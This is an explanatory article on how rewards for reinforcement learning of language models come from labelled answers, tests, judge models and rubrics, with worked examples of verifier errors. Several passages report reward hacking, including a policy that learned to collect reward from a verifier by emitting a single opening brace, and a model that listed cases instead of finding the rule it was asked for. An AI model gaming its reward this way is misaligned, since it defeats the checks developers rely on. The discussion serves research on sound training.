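# Judge models and labelled ground truth as reward signals in reinforcement learning for generative models

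## How a model's output becomes a reward

Developers of generative models (programs that produce text, code or images) use reinforcement learning late in training, after the model has learned from large collections of existing material and, usually, from example answers. During reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs instead of copying existing ones. Each output receives a numerical score, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

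The reward is a number that can come from a label or a judge. A label is a stored reference that the developers treat as ground truth, such as the answer to a maths problem, a set of tests for a program, or a record of which of two replies a person preferred. A judge is a language model that reads the output and returns a verdict. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a model trained on people's preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from checking the output against an answer or a test suite. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), it comes from another model's judgement. The boundaries between these methods are loose, and developers often use more than one of them to train a single model before release.

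### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy. The software draws a prompt from a dataset, and the policy generates one or more outputs, sampling at random so that attempts at the same prompt differ. A scorer gives each output a number. An optimiser then slightly adjusts the policy's parameters, and the process repeats with new prompts. *PaperSearchQA* (2026), a study of models that search scientific papers, calls this the "generate-verify-reinforce" loop.

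The number of outputs sampled per prompt varies. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 maths questions, sampling 64 outputs per question and updating the model once after each round of sampling. NVIDIA trained *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), a model meant to run on local hardware, in tool use with batches of 32 prompts and 16 outputs per prompt.

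The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the update multiplies the direction in parameter space that would make an output more likely by a number that rates how good the output was. The output becomes more probable if the number is positive and less probable if it is negative. In most of this work, a whole output, which may run to thousands of tokens (word pieces), gets one score, and the simpler algorithms apply it to every token. The score therefore doesn't show which part of the output was good. If a solution has a bad step in the middle but ends with the right answer, these algorithms reinforce the bad step as strongly as the rest.

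At this stage, the policy learns only from a single number assigned to each output. This number is the proxy reward. It stands in for the true reward, which is the score the output would get from an error-free check of what the designer wants. Researchers call it reward hacking when the policy raises its proxy reward while its true reward stalls or falls.

### Where the score comes from

The simplest scorer is an answer checker, a program that compares the output with a label by fixed rules. If the stored answer to a maths problem is 1/2, the program extracts the policy's final answer and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Someone still has to decide what counts as a match. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used an open-source tool called Math-Verify instead of exact matching, because 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 are the same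 number. Before starting, they also removed proofs, which answer matching can't check, multiple-choice questions, which a policy can answer without useful reasoning, and some synthetic problems, whose stored answers might be wrong, leaving 261,440 problems.

For code, the label is usually a set of unit tests. For example, the policy writes a function to sort a list, the software runs it on prepared inputs, and the output receives a reward of 1 if every test passes. Some set-ups give partial credit instead, such as the share of tests passed.

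Answer checkers and tests need tasks that have a checkable answer. As *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out, RLVR is only as useful as the supply of verifiable ground truth. For a request such as "explain this contract to my grandmother", no answer key exists, and the older solution is a reward model: a model trained on preference labels to give any output a single number. People see two outputs to the same prompt and mark the better one. Training then fits the scores to a formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

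P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two outputs, and r is the reward model's score. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of two points about 0.88. During training, the loss for each labelled pair is −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)), which shrinks as the preferred output's score rises relative to the rejected output's. Because only the difference between scores matters, adding 100 to every score changes nothing, and a reward of 3.2 means little unless it is compared with the score of another output for the same prompt.

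A judge that sees the label works as an answer checker that tolerates more variation in wording. If the stored answer to a medical question is "hypokalaemia" and the policy writes "the patient's potassium is too low", a string comparison fails, but a language model given both can recognise them as the same answer. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) used both methods to filter example data for visual tool use. Rules matched the structured answers, while a model judged whether free-form answers were equivalent to the reference and had to report a confidence of at least 0.90. This filter selected training examples rather than computing rewards, but the check works the same way inside a reinforcement learning loop.

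Without a label, the judge has to rely on its own knowledge. A well-known prompt of this kind, reproduced in the RLHF textbook, comes from the chatbot evaluation MT-Bench. It instructs the model to act as an impartial judge of two replies to a user's question, consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, ignore the order and length of the replies, and finish with a verdict for one reply or a tie. The prompt contains no answer key, so if the question is a hard integral, the verdict is only as reliable as the judge's own grasp of integrals. Researchers also train models specifically for judging, which they call generative reward models. One of these, taken from the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra, supplied the reward in the RLHF stage of *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB*.

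In the last arrangement, a judge applies a rubric, a written list of criteria for the particular prompt. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a set-up in which each criterion has a weight, positive for things the output should do and negative for things it shouldn't, and the judge's verdicts on the criteria combine into one score between 0 and 1. For example, the rubric for a question about chest pain might have three criteria: the reply tells the user to call emergency services (weight 5), asks how long the pain has lasted (weight 3), and avoids jargon (weight 2). An output that meets the first two but not the third scores 8 out of 10, or 0.8.

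Designers can make this kind of reward harsher by adding penalties. In the tool-use training described in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), the reward is the share of required criteria met, minus a penalty for forbidden content. If the model causes an unrequested side effect, the reward cannot rise above zero, however many criteria the output meets. An attempt to reach the environment's backend receives a fixed reward of −0.25.

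According to *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), rubrics were increasingly the default method for open-ended tasks by mid-2026. They fall somewhere between a label and a free judgement, because the criteria are fixed in advance, often by experts, but a model still decides whether the output meets them. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that the reward depends heavily on the quality of that model.

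### Two uses of a label

Labels can contribute to a reward in two ways that are easily confused, and much of the disagreement about rewards depends on the difference. A label can determine the reward directly, as when a program compares the policy's answer with the answer key. Developers can also use labels to train or test a judge, which then gives the reward.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, is the classic example of using human labels to train the judge. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI had contractors rank four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts and trained a reward model on the rankings. It then trained the policy on 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so people's preferences reached the policy only through the reward model.

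The same project used labels to test its reward models. The developers split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and checked the predictions on the fifth. The reward models predicted the held-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose preferences they had trained on. Both figures are close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with each other, about 73%. Recorded preferences count as ground truth by convention, but they are much less reliable than the answer to an integral.

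More recent judges follow the same pattern with other kinds of label. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter verifier (any program or model that marks outputs as correct or incorrect) to match reference labels in a public rubric dataset, then uses it to reward the policy. *Aletheia* (2026) covers code verifiers that are themselves trained by RLVR. They earn reward when their verdicts match the labels, and once trained, they can supervise much larger policies.

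When labels serve directly as the reward, every training prompt needs its own label. A judge trained on a limited set of labels can score outputs for any number of unlabelled prompts, but its mistakes then affect the rewards across all of those prompts.

### Two ways to be wrong

A pass/fail scorer can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a wrong output that gets the reward, such as a sorting function that crashes on an empty list but passes because no test includes one. A false negative is a correct output that doesn't get the reward, such as an answer of "0.5" that a crude string comparison rejects because the answer key has "1/2".

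*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, defines two separate error rates. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. Youden's index (J) combines them into one figure, the share of correct outputs accepted minus the share of wrong outputs accepted.

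Both definitions depend on first deciding what "correct" means. A solution that reaches the right answer through faulty algebra is a true positive if the designer wants right answers, but a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning. In the second case, an answer checker will regularly produce false positives even when it works as designed.

### From score to update

Most of the experiments on these questions use one algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. Older methods trained a second large model to predict how much reward to expect, so that the optimiser could tell a good result from an average one. GRPO drops the second model. It samples a group of outputs to the same prompt and compares them with each other. The advantage of output *i*, the number that sets the size and direction of its update, is

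Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Subtracting the mean suits reward models well, since their scores only have meaning relative to one another.

If two of the eight outputs in a group are correct, a perfect checker returns two 1s and six 0s. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct outputs each get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If a judge replaces the checker and also accepts one wrong output, the mean rises to 0.375, all three accepted outputs get +1.29, and the other five get −0.77.

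| What the verifier accepts | Mean reward | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct outputs | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Both correct outputs and one wrong one | 0.375 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Only one of the two correct outputs | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| All eight, or none | 1 or 0 | 0 | 0 |

The wrong output's advantage has risen from −0.58 to +1.29, while that of the two correct outputs has fallen by about a quarter. Training now reinforces all three equally, because with a yes-or-no reward all accepted outputs in a group share one advantage and all rejected outputs share another, as *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) spells out. In the third row, a false negative instead makes training mildly discourage one correct output and reinforce the other more strongly.

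Wrongly accepting an output has the largest effect on hard prompts, where all eight outputs may be wrong. A perfect checker would give eight 0s, and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. If a judge accepts one of the outputs, that output gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest a yes-or-no reward can produce in a group of eight, and there is no correct output to reward alongside it. How often this happens, and whether the judge favors the same kind of wrong output each time, are empirical questions.

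When all the outputs in a group get the same reward, their advantages are zero and the group provides no learning signal. As *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes, this holds however many of the outputs were wrong. This is a drawback of yes-or-no checking. Lanchantin and colleagues found that roughly half of their maths samples dropped out of each batch because the outputs were all right or all wrong. Reward models give decimal scores, so they almost never produce a tie, but dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. A group with four scores of 0.70 and four of 0.71 gets advantages of −1 and +1, the same as a group with four failures and four successes. If the 0.01 gap is noise, it affects training as much as the difference between failure and success would.

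Partly for such reasons, some researchers subtract the mean but skip the division. According to the textbook, the division biases training toward prompts on which nearly all outputs are right or nearly all are wrong, but these include the hard prompts, where a single success may be the most useful output in the batch.

Many set-ups also include a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a frozen reference model, usually the policy before reinforcement learning. InstructGPT's developers added one to keep the policy from over-optimising the reward model. Many recent runs, including those in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, do not use one.

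Samples are on-policy if the current policy generated them, and off-policy if an older version of it or another model did. GRPO is primarily an on-policy method, but it can use slightly outdated samples by reweighting them. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of better and worse outputs, which can come from any source.

Researchers and developers hold four broad views on where the reward should come from. One is that training should reward outputs against labels wherever labels exist. Another is that a judge model should give the reward, since it can assess answers that no fixed rule can. A third is that labels should be used to train and test the judge before it scores the policy's outputs. The most radical view is that training can work without outside labels.

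## The case for rewarding against labels

Supporters of label-based rewards hold that developers should check outputs against labels wherever labels exist and use a judge model only for the rest. DeepSeek adopted this rule in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), arguing that a fixed check resists manipulation. Such a check has no learned scorer whose weak spots the policy could exploit. Checking against labels also takes less computation. A program compares two short answers in almost no time, whereas a judge that writes out its reasoning can need about as much computation as the policy needed to produce the output, as Yan, Jiang and colleagues point out in *VerifyBench* (2025).

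### The recipes that set the pattern

The term RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's openly documented recipe for turning a base model into an assistant. Training keeps RLHF's KL penalty, and a checking function returns 10 for a correct output and 0 otherwise. The team collected about 30,000 prompts with labels. For GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the function compared the final number in the output with the stored answer. For MATH, a set of competition problems, it used a looser rule for extracting the answer. For instructions with testable constraints, such as a minimum length, each type of constraint had its own function.

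The team also tested whether adding a reward model's score to the correctness reward would help. On GSM8K, correctness alone produced the better policy, and adding the scores made average results across benchmarks noisier. The resulting advice, "Do Not Use the Scores from RM" (the reward model), is based on that one dataset.

RLVR's gains were narrow. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH, but the model's average over twelve benchmarks only went from 64.4 to 64.8, and its safety score fell. Most of the model's conversational behaviour came from an earlier stage, for which no ground-truth labels existed. In that stage, GPT-4o rated four responses to each prompt for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The team paired the top-rated response with a lower-rated one, then used DPO to train the model on about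 271,000 preference pairs, most of them made this way. Even the RLVR stage used a reward model, because the network that predicts how much reward to expect worked best when it started from a reward model's parameters.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) applied the idea on a much larger scale. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, directly from a base model, without the usual step of first training it on example answers. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer (or a program that passed its tests) and one for placing the reasoning between designated tags. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

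DeepSeek said it did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had observed that they are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them would take substantial computation and complicate the pipeline.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model did poorly at writing and open-domain questions. For the released model, DeepSeek therefore added rewards that could not come from an answer key. It trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of replies that DeepSeek-V3 had compared four times each, with the order randomised. It trained a separate safety reward model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training on them could lead to reward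 hacking.

During that final stage, the score on ArenaHard, a test of replies to user requests, rose from 75.6 to 92.3, while AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. The ArenaHard gain warrants some caution because a language model also grades that benchmark, and DeepSeek had used ArenaHard's prompt format to label the training pairs.

### Open recipes in 2026

Since those two reports, open recipes have widened the range of tasks that count as verifiable. *Olmo 3* (2025), also from the Allen Institute, still trained on example answers first, then used DPO and then RLVR, but extended the last stage beyond maths and code. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) put RLVR first, followed by a separate stage for software engineering and a final RLHF stage for the quality of interaction. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) used one RLVR stage for maths, code and science along with safety and chat, which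 rarely have an answer key in the ordinary sense.

By October 2026, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* had described a joint RLVR and RLHF stage that sends each sample to a verifier or a reward model, depending on its task. A month later, *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* treated training on verifiable or rubric-graded tasks as a standard stage. The current disagreement is therefore about which tasks have labels good enough to use directly, and that depends on how exact the check is.

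### How a program checks an answer

An answer checker works in three steps, which Gupta and Joshi describe as extraction, normalisation and an equivalence test. The checker finds the final answer in the output, usually inside a box that the prompt requires. It then removes differences that don't matter, such as spacing, and puts the notation into a standard form. Finally, it compares the result with the stored answer as text, as numbers within a tolerance, or as algebraic expressions.

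Each step can fail. If the policy omits the box, extraction may return nothing, and a correct solution scores 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports a failed comparison in which the stored answer to a probability question was 448/15625 and the checker, which required a fraction, rejected the equivalent decimal, 0.028672.

A tolerance can cause the opposite error, where a checker accepts a wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that found a checker accepting answers that were off by one whenever the stored answer was 10,000 or more, as would happen with a tolerance of one part in ten thousand. The same audit rewrote stored answers in mathematically equivalent forms and ran them through four configurations of common maths checkers. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, so two teams with the same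 answer key can get quite different rewards.

Unit tests avoid most of these problems because they check what a program does, not how it is written. Two sorting functions with no line in common can both pass. But a test suite only samples a program's behaviour, whereas an answer checker has the whole answer to compare with.

### Correct answers that checkers reject

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how often three widely used maths checkers make mistakes. They sampled 1,000 questions from each of four training datasets, had several models answer them, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each output was correct, given the stored answer. GPT-4o's verdicts agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000 (a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.93).

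Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts. On outputs from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, all three checkers had a precision of at least 0.99 on every maths set. Recall was lower and varied a good deal.

| Checker | How it compares | Recall, average of four maths sets | Recall, Skywork-OR1 (hard maths) | Recall, general science |
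|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | Mostly as text | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | Interprets mathematical notation | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify (Hugging Face) | Interprets mathematical notation | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

For example, on a question that asked for an angle, the rules rejected 45° when the key had π/4. The rules' recall also fell as the models improved. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the harder questions that only stronger models can solve, because the rules misjudge answers to those questions more often.

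The precision figures are reassuring, but they depend on the share of outputs that are correct. If a checker accepts 70 of the 80 correct outputs in a batch of 100, a precision of 0.99 means it also accepts an average of about 0.7 of the 20 wrong ones, a false positive rate of 3.5%. With the same error rates but only 5 correct outputs in 100, it would accept about three wrong outputs for every four right ones. Most of the measured precisions were above 0.99, but they came from a strong model that was usually right, and reinforcement learning often uses prompts on which the policy is usually wrong.

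A checker's accuracy depends as much on the form of the answer as on the subject. Yan and colleagues ran Math-Verify on 2,000 human-labelled outputs, half of which were correct. It judged 83.6% of numerical answers and 72.0% of algebraic expressions correctly, but only 19.4% of multiple-choice answers and 8.6% of answers in words. A checker that rejected everything would have scored 50% overall, so false rejections alone can't explain the two lowest figures. The scoring probably counted every parsing failure as an error, whether the answer was right or wrong.

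Language models that saw the stored answer did far better on the same outputs, with GPT-4o mini scoring 92.9% and Qwen3-32B scoring 95.8%. That label contributed a lot to their accuracy, as another judge, Llama 4 Scout, dropped from 90.0% to 74.0% without it.

On maths alone, a model has a smaller advantage. On Skywork-OR1, Huang and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter judge given the stored answer had a recall of 0.880, against 0.877 for Math-Verify, and slightly lower precision. They got a larger gain in recall from a hybrid that checks answers with rules first and uses a model only to recheck those the rules reject. With a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, the hybrid raised average recall by about three points, but it lowered precision on Skywork-OR1 from 0.988 to 0.954.

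Judges do much worse in other measurements. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, a rule checker tested on 500 outputs to MATH problems rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language-model verifier rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones, including a response with empty answer boxes. Much of the difference from Huang and colleagues' results may come from the outputs being judged. The MATH outputs came from a base model, which often produces malformed text, while Huang and colleagues used a model already trained to reason and present an answer.

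For *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer more than 250,000 maths problems four times each. They kept the 226,000 outputs that contained a boxed answer but failed Prime Verifier, a common checker. Two language models reviewed each output, and the team counted a rejection as mistaken only if both judged the answer correct. By that standard, 87,000 of the rejections (38.5%) were mistaken. A manual check of 200 of these found one error by the reviewing models. The most common cause of mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the output or the answer key, followed by formatting and notation.

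The 38.5% is a share of rejected outputs, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all outputs. The model produced roughly a million outputs, so mistaken rejections made up less than 9% of them.

Correct outputs that the verifier rejects matter more than their number suggests, because many fall on prompts where successes are rare. Early in one training run, Prime Verifier found no correct output for 50% of prompts, while the language-model review found none for only 35%. For the 15% of prompts that make up the difference, the policy had produced at least one correct output, but every output in the group received a reward of 0, so GRPO learned nothing from them.

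To correct such rejections, Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, also called TinyV, and used it only when the rules rejected an answer. This added 6% to the cost of training. Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 51.82% to 54.46% for a general policy and from 57.17% to 59.97% for one specialised in maths.

Most of that gain came from one benchmark, HardVerify-Math, which has 250 questions that the team selected because their answers are hard to check. The general policy gained 10 points there and an average of 0.2 on the other three benchmarks, while the specialised policy gained 6.4 points there and an average of 1.6 on the others. The team also chose training questions known to cause false rejections, which favours the repair. But it scored the other three benchmarks with Prime Verifier, which may have rejected some correct answers. The benefit is clear for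 answers that are hard to check and looks small for the rest.

### Errors in tests and answer keys

Test suites tend to make the opposite error, accepting wrong programs. In measurements collected by Gupta and Joshi, success rates on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, fell by as much as 28.9% when researchers expanded the tests 80-fold. They also cite an automated attacker that found a patch known to be wrong that still passed on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks for repairs to real software. Because the attacker searched for such patches deliberately, this figure indicates what a policy could find but is weak evidence of how often wrong patches pass by accident.

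Stricter tests can introduce new errors. When language models wrote extra tests to close the gaps, 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. On MBPP, another set of programming problems, only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed an extended version were actually wrong.

Formal verification comes closer to an exact check, because a program verifier tries to prove that code meets a written specification on every possible input. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) calls such tools "an unusually honest source of reward". It reports that training on their verdicts and explanations raised success on DafnyBench, a set of verified-programming tasks, from 66.1% to 93.5%. But the reward also included an integrity audit that could overrule the verifier. A proof establishes only what the specification states, so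 useless code can receive full reward if the specification is empty or mistaken.

The stored answers can also be wrong. Even a flawless checker then makes both kinds of error on the same prompt, rejecting the correct answer and rewarding any output that repeats the mistake in the key. The reviewing models in the TinyV study found three such questions. Gupta and Joshi report higher error rates in other datasets: 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions, about 20% of the labels in PRM800K (human verdicts on the steps of maths solutions), and 62% of a sample of database-query tasks. These rates vary too much to support a general estimate. They are a reason to audit each dataset before training on it, especially because the survey also cites an experiment in which accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels grew.

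### What a correct answer leaves out

Suppose a policy simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the two 6s. The method is invalid, but the answer is correct, so training reinforces the method too.

Supporters of labels can reply that a policy using a bad method will earn less reward over many problems than one using a sound method. For example, striking out the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but the same trick fails on nearly every other fraction. DeepSeek also saw an advantage in leaving the reasoning unrewarded, because human patterns of reasoning might limit what the policy discovers. R1-Zero learned to check and revise its own work, although it was not specifically rewarded for doing so.

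This defence fails if a shortcut works throughout the training set. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which the task was to find a general rule, but the checker tested only the predictions for the listed cases. After RLVR, one model enumerated the cases without finding any rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

A correctness check also doesn't measure other qualities that users care about. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* lists style, consistency and length among the things a developer may also want to reward. A simple rule can sometimes reward such qualities. To stop its model from mixing languages, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. No comparable rule exists for whether an explanation is clear, and DeepSeek concluded that finding a dependable reward for tasks such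 as writing remained an open problem.

### Whether rejection is the safer error

The usual reply to the evidence on recall is that false rejections do less harm than false acceptances. After a false rejection, the policy can still learn from other correct outputs that are accepted. A false acceptance makes a bad output more likely, so the error can grow as training continues.

Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on code generation that flipped rewards at random while holding Youden's index at 0.3. The policy scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. This gives some support to the argument that false acceptances do more harm, but the difference between the two scores is small compared with the drop from clean rewards in either case.

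*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) has some bearing on the same claim but is more cautious. In one of its experiments, language models replaced the unit tests as the source of reward. The smaller of two judges had slightly higher recall but lower precision, and gave a less useful training signal. The paper warns that this comparison doesn't separate the effects of false positives from those of false negatives, and that its results don't establish that false positives are intrinsically more harmful.

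False rejections also do harm that the reply leaves out. In general science, where Math-Verify missed more than half of the correct answers, Huang and colleagues trained one policy with the rules alone and another with a hybrid verifier. The first scored 41.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the second scored 45.0%. In maths, the hybrid improved the score by 2.3 points. Xu and colleagues point to a less visible harm. Developers often drop problems that their checker can't handle, so the policy never practises on them.

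The argument is therefore strongest for short mathematical answers, where rules almost never accept a wrong answer and reject fairly few right ones. It offers little support for test suites, whose typical error is the dangerous one of accepting wrong solutions. Gupta and Joshi conclude that replacing rules with a judge model exchanges a benign error for a dangerous one only if the policy can learn to trigger the model's false acceptances. A hybrid verifier reduces that risk but does not remove it. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small judge that outperformed the original model on labelled examples, and used it to check only the answers that the rules had rejected. The policy eventually learned to collect the reward with a single character, such as an opening brace.

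## The case for letting a judge model give the reward

Rule-based checking works best on short mathematical answers, which make up a small part of what people ask of a model. Most requests, such as drafting a difficult letter or explaining a diagnosis, have many good answers and no answer key. Supporters of judge rewards argue that training only on tasks a program can check improves performance on those tasks and neglects the rest.

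Rewarding a model only for what a program can check may make its replies worse in other ways. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 32-billion-parameter assistant with different rewards. One copy was rewarded by programs that checked constraints on the form of a reply. Its score on IFEval, which tests such constraints, rose from 84.0 to 89.4, but its ArenaHard scores fell from 71.0 to 63.8 on difficult requests and from 51.6 to 42.5 on creative writing. Another copy, rewarded by a judge with rubrics, scored 76.5 on difficult requests and 58.9 on creative writing, and lost only 1.7 points on IFEval. Because a language model also grades ArenaHard, part of this gain may reflect similarities between the two judges rather than better replies.

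A judge can also score an output on several aims at once, such as accuracy, tone and completeness, and the designer can add an aim by writing another sentence in the judge's instructions. This suits work with many steps. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), a 355-billion-parameter model trained on customer-support tasks with expert-written rubrics improved by 11.4 percentage points on unseen tasks of the same kind. It also gained between 4.5 and 7.4 points on three tests of tool use in other settings.

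### From constitutions to rubrics

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces training on written criteria to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. Its developers wrote a fixed list of principles, the constitution, which a model used to criticise replies and to choose the better of two. The model's choices replaced human preference labels about harmlessness. The name RLAIF comes from this work.

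A constitution applies to every prompt, so its criteria are general, such as "be accurate". A rubric is usually written for one prompt and can include criteria that are useful only for some questions, such as "warns against taking ibuprofen with warfarin". Shan and Shao treat the constitution as a prior distribution over the criteria that might matter, and a rubric as the result of conditioning that prior on the prompt.

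### How a rubric becomes a number

As in the earlier chest-pain example, a rubric reward combines the judge's verdicts on weighted criteria. Zhang and colleagues had a model write the criteria by comparing a stronger model's answer with the policy's and turning the differences into criteria, with a weight of 3 for critical points and 1 for optional ones. The formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also gives credit for avoiding unwanted content:

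R = (weights of wanted criteria met + absolute weights of unwanted criteria avoided) / (sum of all absolute weights)

Suppose the prompt is "Why do water pipes burst in winter?" and the rubric has four criteria:

- The output states that water expands as it freezes (weight 3).
- It explains that hydrogen bonds hold the molecules further apart in ice (weight 3).
- It suggests a way to protect the pipes (weight 1).
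- It claims that cold alone cracks the metal (weight −1).

The absolute values of the weights add up to 8. Output A meets the first two criteria and avoids the false claim, so it scores (3 + 3 + 1) / 8 = 0.875. The table gives the rewards and GRPO advantages for a group of four outputs, first with correct verdicts and then with one mistaken verdict. In the mistaken verdict, the judge credits output B with the hydrogen-bond explanation because B mentions "the structure of the molecules".

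| Output | Correct reward | Advantage | Reward with one mistake | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: expansion and hydrogen bonds | 0.875 | +1.27 | 0.875 | +0.73 |
| B: expansion and a way to protect pipes | 0.625 | +0.35 | 1.000 | +1.10 |
| C: as B, but with the false claim | 0.500 | −0.12 | 0.500 | −0.37 |
| D: vague, with no false claim | 0.125 | −1.50 | 0.125 | −1.46 |

One wrong verdict out of sixteen puts B ahead of A, so training favours the less complete explanation. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls this mistake vacuous credit, in which the judge accepts a general statement in place of the information the criterion requires. If this happens repeatedly, the policy learns to write general statements. Output D shows that even an empty reply would earn 0.125 under this formula for avoiding the false claim.

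The wording of a criterion affects how often such mistakes occur. Zhang and colleagues prefer criteria that contain the knowledge needed to apply them. A judge can apply "Explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding" by looking for that statement, but it needs scientific knowledge to apply "gives a scientifically accurate explanation". Specific criteria need specific questions, so the team rewrote vague requests as concrete scenarios before writing rubrics for them. Their result depended on this step. When they trained a copy of the model with rubrics for the original requests, its score on ArenaHard's difficult requests fell from 71.0 to 68.6.

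A weighted sum also lets minor successes make up for a serious failure. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* prevents this by marking some criteria as essential. The judge gives each criterion no, half or full credit, and the whole reward is zero if the output fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. If the first two criteria in the pipe example were essential, only output A would receive a reward above zero.

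The same method uses either a label or a judge for each criterion. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time or an option letter, a model extracts the value from the output and a program compares it with the stored answer. The extracting model isn't given that answer, so it can't copy it. A judge assesses the remaining criteria. On three training sets of questions about images, this mixture beat ordinary RLVR by 0.8 to 1.7 points, averaged over 15 benchmarks.

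### Scoring one output or comparing two

In the pipe example, the judge scores each output separately, which researchers call pointwise judging. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two outputs and picks the better one. This can be easier when quality is hard to score with a number, as with poems, but a single preference doesn't show which criteria either output met.

The number of comparisons also grows quickly with group size, and a group of 16 outputs contains 120 pairs. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) reduced this to 16 comparisons in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* by placing the outputs in a ring and comparing only neighbours. Each output appears once in the first position and once in the second, which cancels any bias the judge has towards one position. Their judge also had to rank one output above the other, so no group was lost to ties, but forcing a choice between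 two equally good outputs adds noise to the reward.

### Judges at the large developers

Several developers of leading open-weight models now use judges for tasks that programs can't check. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek kept rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify but stopped using reward models that output only a number. For other tasks, the policy itself acts as a generative reward model and scores outputs using rubrics. Reinforcement learning trains its judging alongside its other abilities. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations, because the model applies its own reasoning when it grades.

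DeepSeek describes the resulting scores as highly robust. Self-grading still carries an obvious risk, since a policy and a judge with the same parameters are likely to share gaps in knowledge. The rewards also affect the finished model indirectly, because DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train specialist models for different domains, then combined them by distillation, in which one model learns to match the output probabilities of others.

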